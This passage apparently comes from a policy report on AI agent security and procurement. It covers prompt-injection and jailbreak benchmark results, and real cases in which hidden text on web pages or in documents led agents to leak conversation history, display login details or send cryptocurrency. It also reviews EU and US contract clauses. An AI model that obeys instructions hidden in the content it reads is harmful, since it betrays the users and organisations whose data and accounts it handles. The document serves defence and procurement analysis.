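The choice of denominator matters even more. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 attempts. The overall success rate is 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Against Claude Opus 4.5, only 0.5% of attempts succeeded, but participants beat it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 0.5%, but the 35% would matter more to a buyer whose agent resembled one of those 13 scenarios.

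For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Participants showed no sign of running out of attacks, even against the strongest models.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because real attackers usually know less about the conversation and the agent's tools. But the rates also include inexperienced participants' failures, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. An attacker who starts with a proven attack can succeed much more often than the average. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

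Attacks that work on one model can also work on others. The researchers reran 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, and their success rates on the other models ranged from 44% to 81%. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Testers who reuse attacks from a weak model will therefore overestimate how well a strong one resists attack. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, which suggests that the models share a weakness.

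A model's general ability was a poor guide to its resistance to attack. Across all the models, the correlation between the two was weak and not statistically significant. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a benchmark of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded on 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2.

The co-authors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose models were tested. The organisers reduced the risk of bias by hiding the models' names from participants and shuffling them. For most models, 130 to 160 people took part, though their effort varied.

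Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on agents in software that companies use. The results should be more useful to buyers than those from tests of the models alone.

### Scores in recent system cards

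Model makers report their own tests in system cards, documents that accompany new models. The table shows some of their results from 2026.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct prompt injection | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect prompt injection | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Direct prompt injection | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect prompt injection | 2.87% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Adaptive injection against a coding agent | 2.09% |
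| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive injection against a coding agent | 0.41% |

The GPT-5.6 figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, which describes an August update to the card. OpenAI generated the direct attacks with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find weaknesses in other models. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports the GPT-6 figures as shares of attacks resisted, which the table converts. The Claude figures come from Digital Applied (2026), which analysed the Fable 5 card and notes that the attacker had 200 attempts per scenario.

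According to OpenAI's figures, its models almost always resist a user who tries to override their instructions. But injected instructions hidden in emails, files and web pages, which are the kind the office agent faces, still succeed about 3% of the time.

The companies used different attackers and tasks, so the figures do not show that Claude Fable 5 is seven times as secure as GPT-6 Sol. Each developer also chooses its own tests, and its own attack program may miss weaknesses that outsiders would find. Comparisons within one card are more reliable. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took the same test, so the fall from 2.09% to 0.41% is good evidence of progress on that kind of attack.

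Results for a single model can also differ greatly between uses. According to Superalign's summary of Anthropic's tests, attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200 when the model operated a computer through its screen. Extra safeguards lowered the second figure to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the attacker failed even with 200 attempts, so that result alone would badly mislead someone assessing an agent that clicks through web pages.

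Shared outside tests allow better comparisons. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. Dziemian and colleagues found that the attacks they had collected succeeded 45% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against the newer Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been part of the competition. The security company PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only one known to have produced successful attacks on the still newer Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in that claim, but even one successful attack is enough to show that the model is not immune.

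Model makers also test resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% is the failure rate of the model alone, not of the whole service, because OpenAI also runs misuse classifiers that may stop requests the model does not refuse.

Anthropic's results also depend on whether the model or the service is tested. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's own chatbot improved the results. A company that builds a product on the same model gets this benefit only if it writes comparable instructions.

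### Attacks on real products

Researchers have repeatedly shown that prompt injection works outside benchmarks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) analyses six public demonstrations against real systems. In one, text in a public project on the code-sharing site GitHub led an agent to leak data. Cross describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an attacker obtain data without the user doing anything.

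*Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, from the browser company Brave, reports two more demonstrations. In the first, Brave's researchers asked Mozilla's Tabstack to summarise a web page, and hidden instructions on the page made the agent send the conversation history to an attacker's form. In the second, text in a document made Cotypist, a writing assistant that runs on the user's computer, suggest false content and display login details. Running a model locally keeps data off a provider's servers but does not protect against hostile text in the files the model reads.

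Criminals and other attackers are now trying the technique too:

- In March 2026, the internet company Cloudflare found scripts on its platform with hidden instructions intended to mislead its detection systems, as it reported in Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026).
- In July, the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.
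- In August, Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents in this way.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, from the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also documents injections on real web pages.

This evidence shows that the attacks are possible and that people attempt them. It is much weaker evidence of how often they succeed, because a hidden instruction on a website proves that someone attempted an attack but not that a payment was made. Successful attacks may also go unnoticed, as in the office example, so a lack of reported incidents is poor evidence that none happened.

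TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages measure successful attempts in its test environments, not the probability of a breach in practice. To estimate that probability, an office would also need to know how many hostile emails it receives, how skilled the attackers are and what its agent can do.

### What a low score shows

A low score on a fixed set of attacks shows that the system withstands those attacks and perhaps similar ones. Rerunning the set is useful for checking that an update has not reopened an old weakness, and a low score suggests some protection against attackers who copy published examples. It is little evidence of protection against more determined attackers. None of the 949 fixed attacks that Peters-Gill and colleagues tried worked on GPT-5.5, yet the adaptive attacker in *BrowseSafe++* succeeded against the same model on almost two thirds of its tasks.

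Adaptive tests are the better guide when an agent can do serious damage, because an attacker can buy access to the same model, practise in private and send only the finished attack. The attacks that CAISI developed in one simulated environment worked in three others, and those that beat Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on other models. However, a criminal who emails a single office often cannot watch its agent's responses or revise the message 64 times unnoticed, which is a good reason not to read an adaptive score as a forecast.

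A low score in an adaptive test means that attackers with a certain level of skill, knowledge and effort mostly failed. It does not prove that the system is secure. Nasr and colleagues argue that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and the result is only as convincing as the attempt to break it.

Test results don't cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet, and they can become outdated when the supplier changes the model. *JevBreak* (2026) compared two versions of a system called JEV on 981 attacks. The newer version failed on 308 of them, down from 358 for the older one. But 57 of the newer version's failures were on attacks that the older one had withstood, so a buyer who relied on the old test report would not have known about them.

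Test results for limits on permissions stay valid longer, because those limits do not depend on how an attacker words an instruction. Testers still have to recheck the limits whenever the software or permissions change, but they do not have to guess what the next attacker will write.

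## How do EU public buyers write the requirement into contracts?

Public buyers in the EU can attach a set of model clauses to the purchase of an AI system. The clauses turn much of Article 15 of the AI Act into promises by the supplier to the buyer, and these promises can take effect before the Act's own duties do. The clauses do not define how well a system must resist attack, so the buyer has to add that in an annex.

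If a city council buys the personnel agent in early 2027, Article 15 may not bind the agent's provider until 2030. Until then, the council's protection against CVs designed to manipulate the agent depends largely on the contract.

### From Amsterdam to the 2025 version

The clauses are based on contract terms that the city of Amsterdam wrote for buying algorithms. In April 2023, the Public Buyers Community, a network that the Commission supports, released the first draft for AI as the European Commission's *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of artificial intelligence* (2023). More than 40 experts from public bodies, universities and industry took part in the review, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins. Jeroen Naves of the Dutch law firm Pels Rijcken drafted the revised version of September 2023. The European Commission (2023) hosts this version, which carries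 a notice that it is not an official EU document.

Both drafts followed the proposal for the AI Act, so the community updated them once the Act was law and published the new texts on 5 March 2025. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* offers a full version for high-risk systems, a light version for other systems, and a commentary on how to use them. In May 2026, that page listed nothing newer, and the OECD's *Model Contractual Clauses for the Public Procurement of Non-High-Risk AI* (2026) still described the text dated February 2025.

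The full version is the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). According to its disclaimer, it is a working document that "does not reflect an official position of the European Commission", and those who use it bear full responsibility. No law requires buyers to use the clauses. They form a schedule to a larger contract, which must set the terms on acceptance, payment and liability.

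The commentary describes the clauses as "intended to apply until the AI Act is fully applicable" (quoted in the Oregon State Bar's *A resource map EU model clauses for AI procurement*). The Digital Omnibus has since extended that period by more than a year.

### What the supplier promises in Article 8

Under Article 8 of the high-risk version, the supplier promises an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, safety and cybersecurity" and consistent performance in those respects. The article refers to Annex G for the levels of accuracy and the metrics. Before delivery, the supplier must implement "at least" the measures in Annex H. The article does not affect the supplier's duties under Article 15 of the Act.

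Annex H contains a blank for the measures, followed by two paragraphs on faults and attacks that come almost word for word from Article 15. There are some differences, though:

| Subject | Article 15 of the Act | Model clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Qualities the system needs | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The same, plus safety |
| Period | The system's lifecycle | From delivery to the end of the contract, under Article 9 of the clauses |
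| Measures against AI-specific attacks | Solutions must include them "where appropriate" | Solutions "may include" them "where appropriate" |
| Type of measure against attacks | Technical | Technical and organisational |
| End of the list of attacks | "Model flaws" | "Model flaws, which could lead to harmful decision-making" |

Changing "must" to "may" weakens the clause. Under the Act, a provider that only filters incoming CVs has to justify the lack of measures to detect and contain attacks, whereas under Annex H it could reply that such measures were optional. The annex still states that the system "shall be resilient" to attacks, and the fourth paragraph of Article 8 preserves the stricter duty wherever the Act applies. But the Act may not apply to the council's agent for years, and until then only the annex's weaker wording would apply.

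A supplier could also use the extra words at the end of the list to argue that it covers only attacks that lead to a harmful decision. That would exclude a hidden instruction that makes the agent leak other candidates' scores. The council could answer that the words qualify only "model flaws", or rely on the general sentence about resilience.

The council can use the reference to organisational measures to require, for example, that the supplier keep staff on call to handle incidents.

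The clauses leave other uncertainties in the Act unresolved. They do not name prompt injection, and Annex H, like the Act, describes attackers as "unauthorised third parties", which may not include a recruiter who jailbreaks the agent. However, Article 2 of the clauses requires the supplier to evaluate risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, so the supplier cannot ignore jailbreaking by recruiters altogether.

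### If the annexes stay blank

Annex G contains only an instruction to describe the required levels of accuracy. Completing it gives the buyer a say in the accuracy requirements that the Act does not provide, because under the Act the provider chooses the accuracy metric.

No annex does the same for robustness or cybersecurity. Annex H calls for measures the supplier takes, but not for a level of resistance the system must reach. If the council writes "remove invisible text from CVs", a supplier that does so has carried out that measure even if half of all visible instructions still fool the agent. The council can add a maximum attack success rate, but the template doesn't suggest one.

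If the council signs the contract without completing Annex H, the duty to implement "at least" the listed measures has almost no content. The supplier still owes an "appropriate" level of security, and also the resilience described in the annex's printed paragraphs, unless someone deleted those paragraphs along with the instructions for completing the annex. To show a breach, the council would have to prove that the level of security was not appropriate, with no agreed test for measuring it. The supplier might argue that the blank shows neither party thought any particular measure necessary. How a court would treat that argument depends on national contract law.

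The general promise still applies when the annex has been completed. The listed measures are a minimum, so the council could still argue that the system as a whole is not secure enough, although the supplier would have a stronger defence if it had done everything on the list.

### Tests and test reports

Several other clauses make Article 8 more useful. Under Article 2, the supplier must test the system before delivery against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds, much as the Act requires. If the buyer asks, the supplier must also test it in the buyer's environment. Testing there is especially valuable for an agent, because the damage an injection can do depends on the mailboxes, folders and permissions the agent has there.

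By delivery, the supplier must hand over records of the risks it identified, the measures it took and the tests it performed. Annex C adds test logs, signed and dated test reports, and a description of the cybersecurity measures. It also covers any pre-trained systems from other companies and their licence terms, so the council would learn which language model the agent uses. Under the Act alone, a buyer is generally entitled only to the instructions for use.

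Article 2 does not specify who defines the thresholds, and it leaves the supplier to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose the supplier sets a maximum attack success rate of 5% and measures 4%. If 20 applicants a year hide instructions in their CVs and their attempts are independent, there is a 56% chance that at least one succeeds. The council may find that far too high, even though the supplier has met its own threshold and documented the test properly.

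The definition of delivery also favours the supplier, because delivery takes place when the supplier tells the buyer that the system meets all agreed conditions and is ready for use. A buyer that wants to test the system with its own attacks before accepting or paying for it needs a term in the main contract that allows this.

### Audits and claims

Article 20 lets the buyer audit the supplier once per calendar year, and again for any substantial modification. The supplier must provide information, explain its risk management, make staff available for interviews and open its premises. The buyer may appoint an independent auditor and publish the conclusions. The buyer pays the auditor, and also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its costs unless the audit reveals a failure to perform.

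These rights are strong for checking documents and procedures but less clear for checking resistance to attack, because Article 20 does not mention red-teaming or access to the running system. The council could argue that an "other type of inspection" includes a simulated attack, but the supplier could object that the article's examples all concern information, people and places. The article also does not bind the company that makes the underlying language model, which is not a party to the contract.

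After an audit, a supplier that has breached "the obligations under this article" must fix the defects within a reasonable period that the buyer sets, or it is in default. Read literally, "this article" means the audit article itself, so a supplier that cooperated fully in an audit that found poor security might argue that the deadline does not apply. The surrounding text suggests a broader meaning, since the audit covers all the supplier's obligations, and Article 13 separately requires immediate corrective action when the supplier considers, or has reason to consider, that the system does not conform. A buyer can avoid the argument by changing "this article" to "these clauses".

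Article 18 may matter more than Article 8 once an attack has succeeded, because it requires the supplier to indemnify the buyer against third-party claims over infringements of data protection rights that result from using the system. If a hidden instruction made the agent send out hundreds of applicants' files and the applicants sued the council, the council could try to pass the cost on to the supplier without proving that the agent's security was below an "appropriate" level. The supplier would probably reply that the attacker or the council's own settings caused the infringement. Article 18 would not help with an inflated score unless someone brought a claim that a comparable right had been infringed.

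### Changes after delivery

An update to the agent can make earlier test results out of date. The clauses define the AI system to include new versions, and Article 9 requires the system to comply until the contract ends, so the promise of appropriate security still covers the agent after an update.

The duty to check the updated agent is narrower, because the supplier must carry out a new conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification". The European Commission's high-risk version defines this as a change that the supplier did not foresee or plan in its first assessment and that either affects compliance with the clauses or alters the system's intended purpose.

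The duty to reassess depends on whether a change affects compliance, but if the supplier replaces the agent's language model, the parties may not know this until someone tests the new model. A supplier could also include future model updates in its first assessment to keep them outside the definition. The duty applies to modifications "by the Supplier", so if the model's maker updates it remotely, the supplier could say that it modified nothing.

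The supplier must continue managing risk throughout the contract and send the buyer each new version of the records without delay. The records would show any new tests, but Article 2 does not require the supplier to repeat attack tests after each update.

### The light version

The light version is for systems that are not high-risk under the Act but could still endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Its Finnish translation, the European Commission's *Mallisopimuslausekkeet muiden kuin suuririskisten tekoälyjärjestelmien julkisia hankintoja varten (MCC-AI-High-Light-lausekkeet)* (2025), has the same three promises in Article 8 and the same references to Annexes G and H. It omits only the paragraph on Article 15 of the Act. The supplier must still test the system against thresholds set in advance and, on request, test it in the buyer's environment.

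The main losses are in oversight of the supplier:

| Subject | High-risk version | Light version |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | Required | No clause |
| Conformity assessment | Before delivery and after substantial modifications | No clause |
| Proof of compliance | Information on request, plus audits | Information on request |
| Duty to correct defects | Yes | Yes |
| Changes that count as substantial | Only those the supplier had not planned | Planned and unplanned ones |

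The last difference makes the light version stricter about model updates. An update that affects compliance is a substantial modification even if the supplier announced it in advance, and the supplier must then update the documentation.

An office agent that only summarises mail would normally fall under the light version, although a hidden instruction can make it act against its user as easily as it can a recruitment agent. Under the light version, the buyer could demand test reports but would have no contractual right to send in an auditor. According to the law firm Cooley's *Model contractual clauses for AI procurement in the EU*, the commentary suggests audit mechanisms even for systems that pose no clear risks. A buyer that follows this advice has to copy Article 20 from the high-risk version or use that version throughout. The second option is possible because the parties may list any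 algorithmic system in the high-risk version's Annex A, even one that the Act does not count as AI.

### An "empty shell"?

Albert Sanchez-Graells, who writes on public procurement law, is the best-known critic of the clauses. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, he calls Article 8 "but an empty shell" because it leaves all the substance to two annexes, one blank and the other almost blank.

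The clauses set no substantive limits, so each buyer has to cite a technical standard, negotiate limits with the supplier, or compare limits that bidders propose. In 2023, Sanchez-Graells predicted that the buyer would be a "rule-taker" in every case, because standards bodies or suppliers would have written the rule. He argued that only a few skilled and well-funded buyers could fill in the annexes themselves, and that they would probably have reached similar terms without a template. Other buyers might believe that attaching the clauses had solved the problem. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, also warned that the 2023 draft rested on questionable assumptions and would not fully address AI risk.

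The European Commission's *EU model contractual AI clauses to pilot in procurements of AI* told buyers in 2023 to assess case by case whether the clauses were "sufficient and proportionate" and to adapt them to each purchase. Sanchez-Graells quotes the 2025 commentary as stating that the clauses "do not constitute a full contractual agreement". This approach makes sense because AI systems differ so much that a single figure in Article 8 would suit hardly any purchase.

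That explains why Article 8 contains no number, but it doesn't explain the lack of examples in Annex H. The drafters could have supplied sample entries for common types of system, each with a test and a threshold for the buyer to adjust. Sanchez-Graells wants a library of such options for every annex, which would keep the template flexible and help the buyers who need it most.

The text of Article 8 supports Sanchez-Graells's criticism, but the criticism goes too far if it extends to the clauses as a whole. The clauses give buyers concrete rights to test reports, on-site tests, audits and indemnity, most of which the Act does not. These rights help a buyer find out how well a system resists attack, though Article 2 leaves the supplier to judge whether that resistance is good enough.

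Standards bodies currently have less influence over Article 8 than the criticism suggests, and suppliers are more likely to fill the gap. If the council's contract only cited the draft cybersecurity standard, the supplier would probably still decide how many attacks may succeed. The 2025 clauses also dropped the reference to recognised standards in the 2023 article on record-keeping, which Sanchez-Graells had quoted.

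Sanchez-Graells goes further and proposes that an independent authority approve purchases of AI and certify the standards they rely on. That would require new legislation, but a buyer can complete Annex H today if it has or can hire someone who understands the attacks.

### Who uses the clauses

The European Commission's *Procurement of AI* page announces translations into all EU languages and invites public bodies to pilot the clauses and send feedback, but it gives no pilot results. Translations and downloads make the clauses easy to adopt, but they don't show that buyers complete Annex H or that a supplier has ever had to fix a system because of Article 8.

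The Oregon State Bar article calls the clauses "battle-tested" and says private firms are increasingly adopting them, but it names no firm or contract. The law firms it quotes say only that private buyers could use the clauses or might find them helpful. *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, likewise says only that the clauses "may influence" how companies buy AI.

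According to datenrecht, a Swiss website on data law, the commentary considers the clauses unsuitable as a package for organisations outside the public sector, which may borrow parts after assessing each clause. For a private company that buys an office agent, the most useful parts are probably the rights to test reports and audits. If the company copied Article 8 without a completed Annex H, the contract would barely define what "appropriate" means.

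## How do US federal buyers write the requirement into contracts?

US federal agencies buy AI under two White House memoranda. Since October 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, has also had to include a special clause in its contracts for language models. This clause is compulsory, unlike the EU model clauses, and gives the government a clearer right than they do to test the running system. But it mainly protects government data, and each agency decides how well a system must resist adversarial inputs.

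### The 2025 memoranda on using and buying AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued memoranda M-25-21 and M-25-22 in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. The memoranda bind agencies, so a supplier has to meet a requirement in them only if the agency writes it into the contract.

M-25-21 sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, under conditions that reflect real use, and assess its likely impact. It must then monitor the system's performance and security and make sure people can intervene. An agency without access to the model or its source code can test the system by sending queries and observing the outputs, which is enough for a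 basic prompt injection test because most attackers have no more access.

A personnel agent that screens applicants for federal jobs would probably count as high-impact. An office agent that only summarises mail probably would not.

M-25-22 applies to most AI purchases, whether or not the system is high-impact, but not to national security systems or to common commercial products that merely contain some AI. It directs agencies to include contract terms on data rights, privacy, dependence on one supplier, and continued testing and monitoring. It also restricts suppliers' use of government data to train their models, a rule that GSA later put in its own clause, as Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* notes.

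Neither memorandum requires a particular attack test or sets a maximum attack success rate. Both still appear to be in force. GSA relied on both in the first draft of its clause in March 2026. In August, *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, 2026) cited M-25-22's call for clear and specific requirements. The law firm Bradley (2026) reads M-25-22 as directing all agencies to adopt requirements similar to GSA's, and expects government-wide rules to follow.

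### The March 2026 draft

On 6 March 2026, GSA released a first draft of clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which covered all types of AI. The clause can affect purchases across the government because other agencies order from standing contracts that GSA manages, such as the Multiple Award Schedule.

The draft's security terms required the supplier to take reasonable measures to protect government data from loss, alteration and unauthorised disclosure, keep it separate from other customers' data, and monitor continuously for unauthorised access. The draft did not mention adversarial examples, prompt injection or jailbreaks.

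An agency could still have used these terms after some attacks. If a hidden instruction in an email made the office agent send out a file, the agency could argue that the supplier had failed to take reasonable measures against disclosure. An applicant's inflated score would be a harder case, because no data leaves the system. The draft counted the system's outputs as government data, so the agency might call a false score "corruption" of that data. The supplier could reply that the term covers damage to stored records, not a model's scoring errors.

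The draft also required the supplier to report any confirmed or suspected security incident within 72 hours of discovering it, send daily updates until it was resolved, and keep the logs for at least 90 days. The draft used the federal definition of an incident, which includes an event that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, so the leaked file would qualify. But the 72 hours start when the supplier discovers the incident, and it may not discover an attack in which an authorised agent used its ordinary tools.

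One term in the draft could have weakened protection against jailbreaks by barring the AI system from refusing a government request on the basis of the supplier's own "discretionary policies". The draft did not require suppliers to retrain their models, so refusals learned in training could stay. It was less clear whether suppliers could keep filters they had added to block dangerous answers, because removing those would not require retraining.

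Suppliers also had to disclose whether they had modified a system to comply with a non-US regulatory framework. A company that had hardened its agent to meet Article 15 of the EU AI Act would have had to report this within 30 days of winning the contract.

Contractors objected to the draft's breadth. The Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) criticised several terms, including those on incident reporting. The law firm Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The draft would have made this company responsible for its AI provider's compliance with every term.

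### The narrower June draft

GSA published a second draft on 17 June, now titled "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems (LLMs)". Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the new draft covered only language models that handle government data, but extended to all GSA contracts. The limit to language models excluded most predictive models, so the clause no longer offered a buyer of an image classifier any protection, even for data.

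The June draft dropped the part of the March draft that licensed the government to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose" and banned refusals. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), it also protected trade secrets and required the government to give a contractor written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for breach. PubKGroup, a publisher on government contracts, lists among the June draft's main requirements a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which was also in the March draft.

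Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) describe in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* how duties would have passed down the supply chain to developers, operators, integrators and service providers, including companies with no government contract. PSC (2026), an association of service contractors, welcomed the stronger protection for suppliers' intellectual property but called these duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. These developers may not know that an agency is using their model.

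Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that other companies objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the "unbiased AI principles", which came from a 2025 executive order and required models to be truthful and politically neutral. The Business Software Alliance (2026) wanted GSA to rely on FedRAMP, the government's existing security programme for cloud services, rather than duplicate its rules. That would save suppliers some paperwork, but FedRAMP's controls come from NIST's SP 800-53, most of which NIST wrote for ordinary software.

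The reported objections were about cost, ownership, foreign models and political neutrality. Resistance to attack was not a major issue in the debate, although it affects whether a supplier can keep its promises about data.

### Which contracts the final clause covers

GSA issued the final text at the end of September 2026 as a class deviation, an approved departure from its purchasing regulation for a whole group of contracts. GSA's contracting officers could use the text immediately and had to use it from 19 October. The deviation stays in force until GSA withdraws it or replaces it through formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comments.

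According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause applies when the government buys a language model, or a product such as a chatbot, agent or document tool in which a language model is a material feature, and government data goes into or comes out of the model. Both the office agent and the personnel agent would qualify. The clause generally does not apply to AI that contractors use only in their own systems. It could therefore fail to cover a consultant's research agent that picks up a hidden instruction on a web page and passes false information into a government report.

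GSA plans to use the clause in its government-wide contracts, including the Federal Supply Schedule, according to Alston & Bird. The clause protects an agency that orders an agent through one of these contracts, but the agency has to write its own terms if it buys the agent under its own contract.

Older contracts do not change automatically. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), GSA's memo issuing these changes, lets contracting officers add new terms to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration", which means the supplier must get something of value in return.

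| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All AI capabilities | Language models that process government data | Products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Companies behind the supplier | The supplier is responsible for all of them | Duties pass to four types of company in the supply chain | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data and do certain AI work |
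| Tools for government tests | The supplier must provide them | Government tests remain | The supplier must make best efforts to provide them |
| Suspension of use | Until the supplier resolves performance issues | Until the supplier resolves performance issues | At any time |

The rule on subcontractors follows an argument Nvidia made over the summer, that obligations should depend on who handles the data, not on who made the model. If the office agent sends each email to a model maker's servers, the maker handles government data and takes on duties under the clause. The maker probably has no such duties if the supplier downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, because the maker never sees the data. The supplier must then deal with the model's weaknesses alone, although it can retrain the model.

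### Tests the government can run

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes a clause that gives the government the right to conduct automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". This part of the clause does not name prompt injection, but an agency can reasonably count it under safety or choose it as another factor.

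Zava (2026) notes in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the government may test the system as deployed and configured for its users. An agency can therefore test the office agent with its actual mailboxes, permissions and filters, rather than the model alone. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, so a supplier's standard terms probably could not forbid such tests.

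The right has two limits. The supplier now only has to make "best efforts" to provide the testing tools, whereas the March draft required it to provide them. The right also covers only automated assessments on one reading, so it may not extend to manual attempts to break the system. That matters because Nasr and colleagues found that human attackers succeeded in scenarios where their automated search failed. An agency that wants human red-teaming should ask for it in the order.

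According to the law firm Parker Poe (2026), the June draft let the government keep its benchmarks secret unless it took adverse action because of the results. Secrecy stops the supplier from training the system to pass the test, but a supplier that knows only its score may struggle to find and fix the weakness.

The clause sets no minimum level of performance. If hidden instructions change the office agent's behavior in 5% of tests, the government can suspend its use. But without an agreed threshold, the agency would struggle to show that the supplier had breached the contract and must repair the agent or return money. Even if the government terminates the contract for breach, the clause caps the supplier's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order.

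### Changes of model and records of an agent's actions

Before replacing a model, the supplier must make reasonable efforts to give the government access to both the old and the new one for at least 30 days if the new version is major, or 15 days if it is minor. Automated attacks fit easily into either period, but a three-week human exercise like the competition against 13 models would fit only into the longer one. If another company controls the model, as with many agents, the supplier need only pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to arrange access to the successor once it is available.

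The supplier must also report a material change within seven days of identifying it if the change weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes the system perform worse. Zava notes that the changed model may already be in use by then, so this is not advance warning. An update that makes an agent more likely to obey hidden instructions arguably weakens a behavioural constraint, but a supplier that never tests for prompt injection will not identify the change. A supplier may also argue that a new version is not weaker if it resists more attacks overall, even if it fails against some that the old version withstood.

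For agents, the clause requires a summary of the recorded intermediate actions and the sources the agent retrieved information from. After the office attack, such a summary could show that the agent read an outside email, opened an unrelated file and then sent the file, which would help investigators tell an injection from an employee's request. The requirement covers only steps the system performs and records, so an agency should check a sample before relying on the summaries.

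### Data protection or resistance to attack?

None of the terms that Wiley, Will and Zava describe in the final clause requires a particular level of resistance to adversarial inputs. The clause protects data, and resistance is relevant mainly when an attack threatens that data.

Three hidden instructions in an email to a federal office show the difference:

- The first makes the agent send a personnel file to an outsider. This is a disclosure of government data, and the agency has its strongest claim.
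- The second makes the agent give a false account number in a summary. The agency can point to the supplier's duty to make reasonable efforts to configure the model for accuracy, but the supplier can reply that it made those efforts and an attacker defeated them.
- The third makes the agent delete a calendar entry. Whether the clause helps may depend on whether the agency can treat the deletion as damage to its data.

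The supplier must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. A successful injection is not necessarily a violation, because a supplier can take reasonable precautions and still fail to stop an attack. An agency that wants to hear about every successful attack should require the supplier to report each one.

Critics of the drafts mostly welcomed the final version. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called it a stronger foundation for safeguarding government data. GSA removed the list of "unbiased AI principles", but suppliers must still provide documentation related to them on request. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content", a term nobody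 has defined. She wants requirements that contractors and the public can understand.

Her objection also applies to security. "Safety" is as open-ended as "ideological content", so a supplier cannot tell from the clause which attacks the government will try or what result it will accept. GSA could defend the open-ended wording as Nolte and colleagues defend the EU AI Act's. But an individual order can be more specific, because the agency knows which tools the agent will have and how much harm a successful attack could do.

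### Prompt injection in defence law

Congress was more explicit about attacks when it passed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 in December 2025. Section 1512 gave the Defense Department 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to develop a department-wide policy on the security of its AI systems. The policy must address threats including prompt injection, jailbreaks, tampering with models, data leaks, theft of a model through its outputs, and malicious code hidden in model files. It must also set standards for testing and monitoring.

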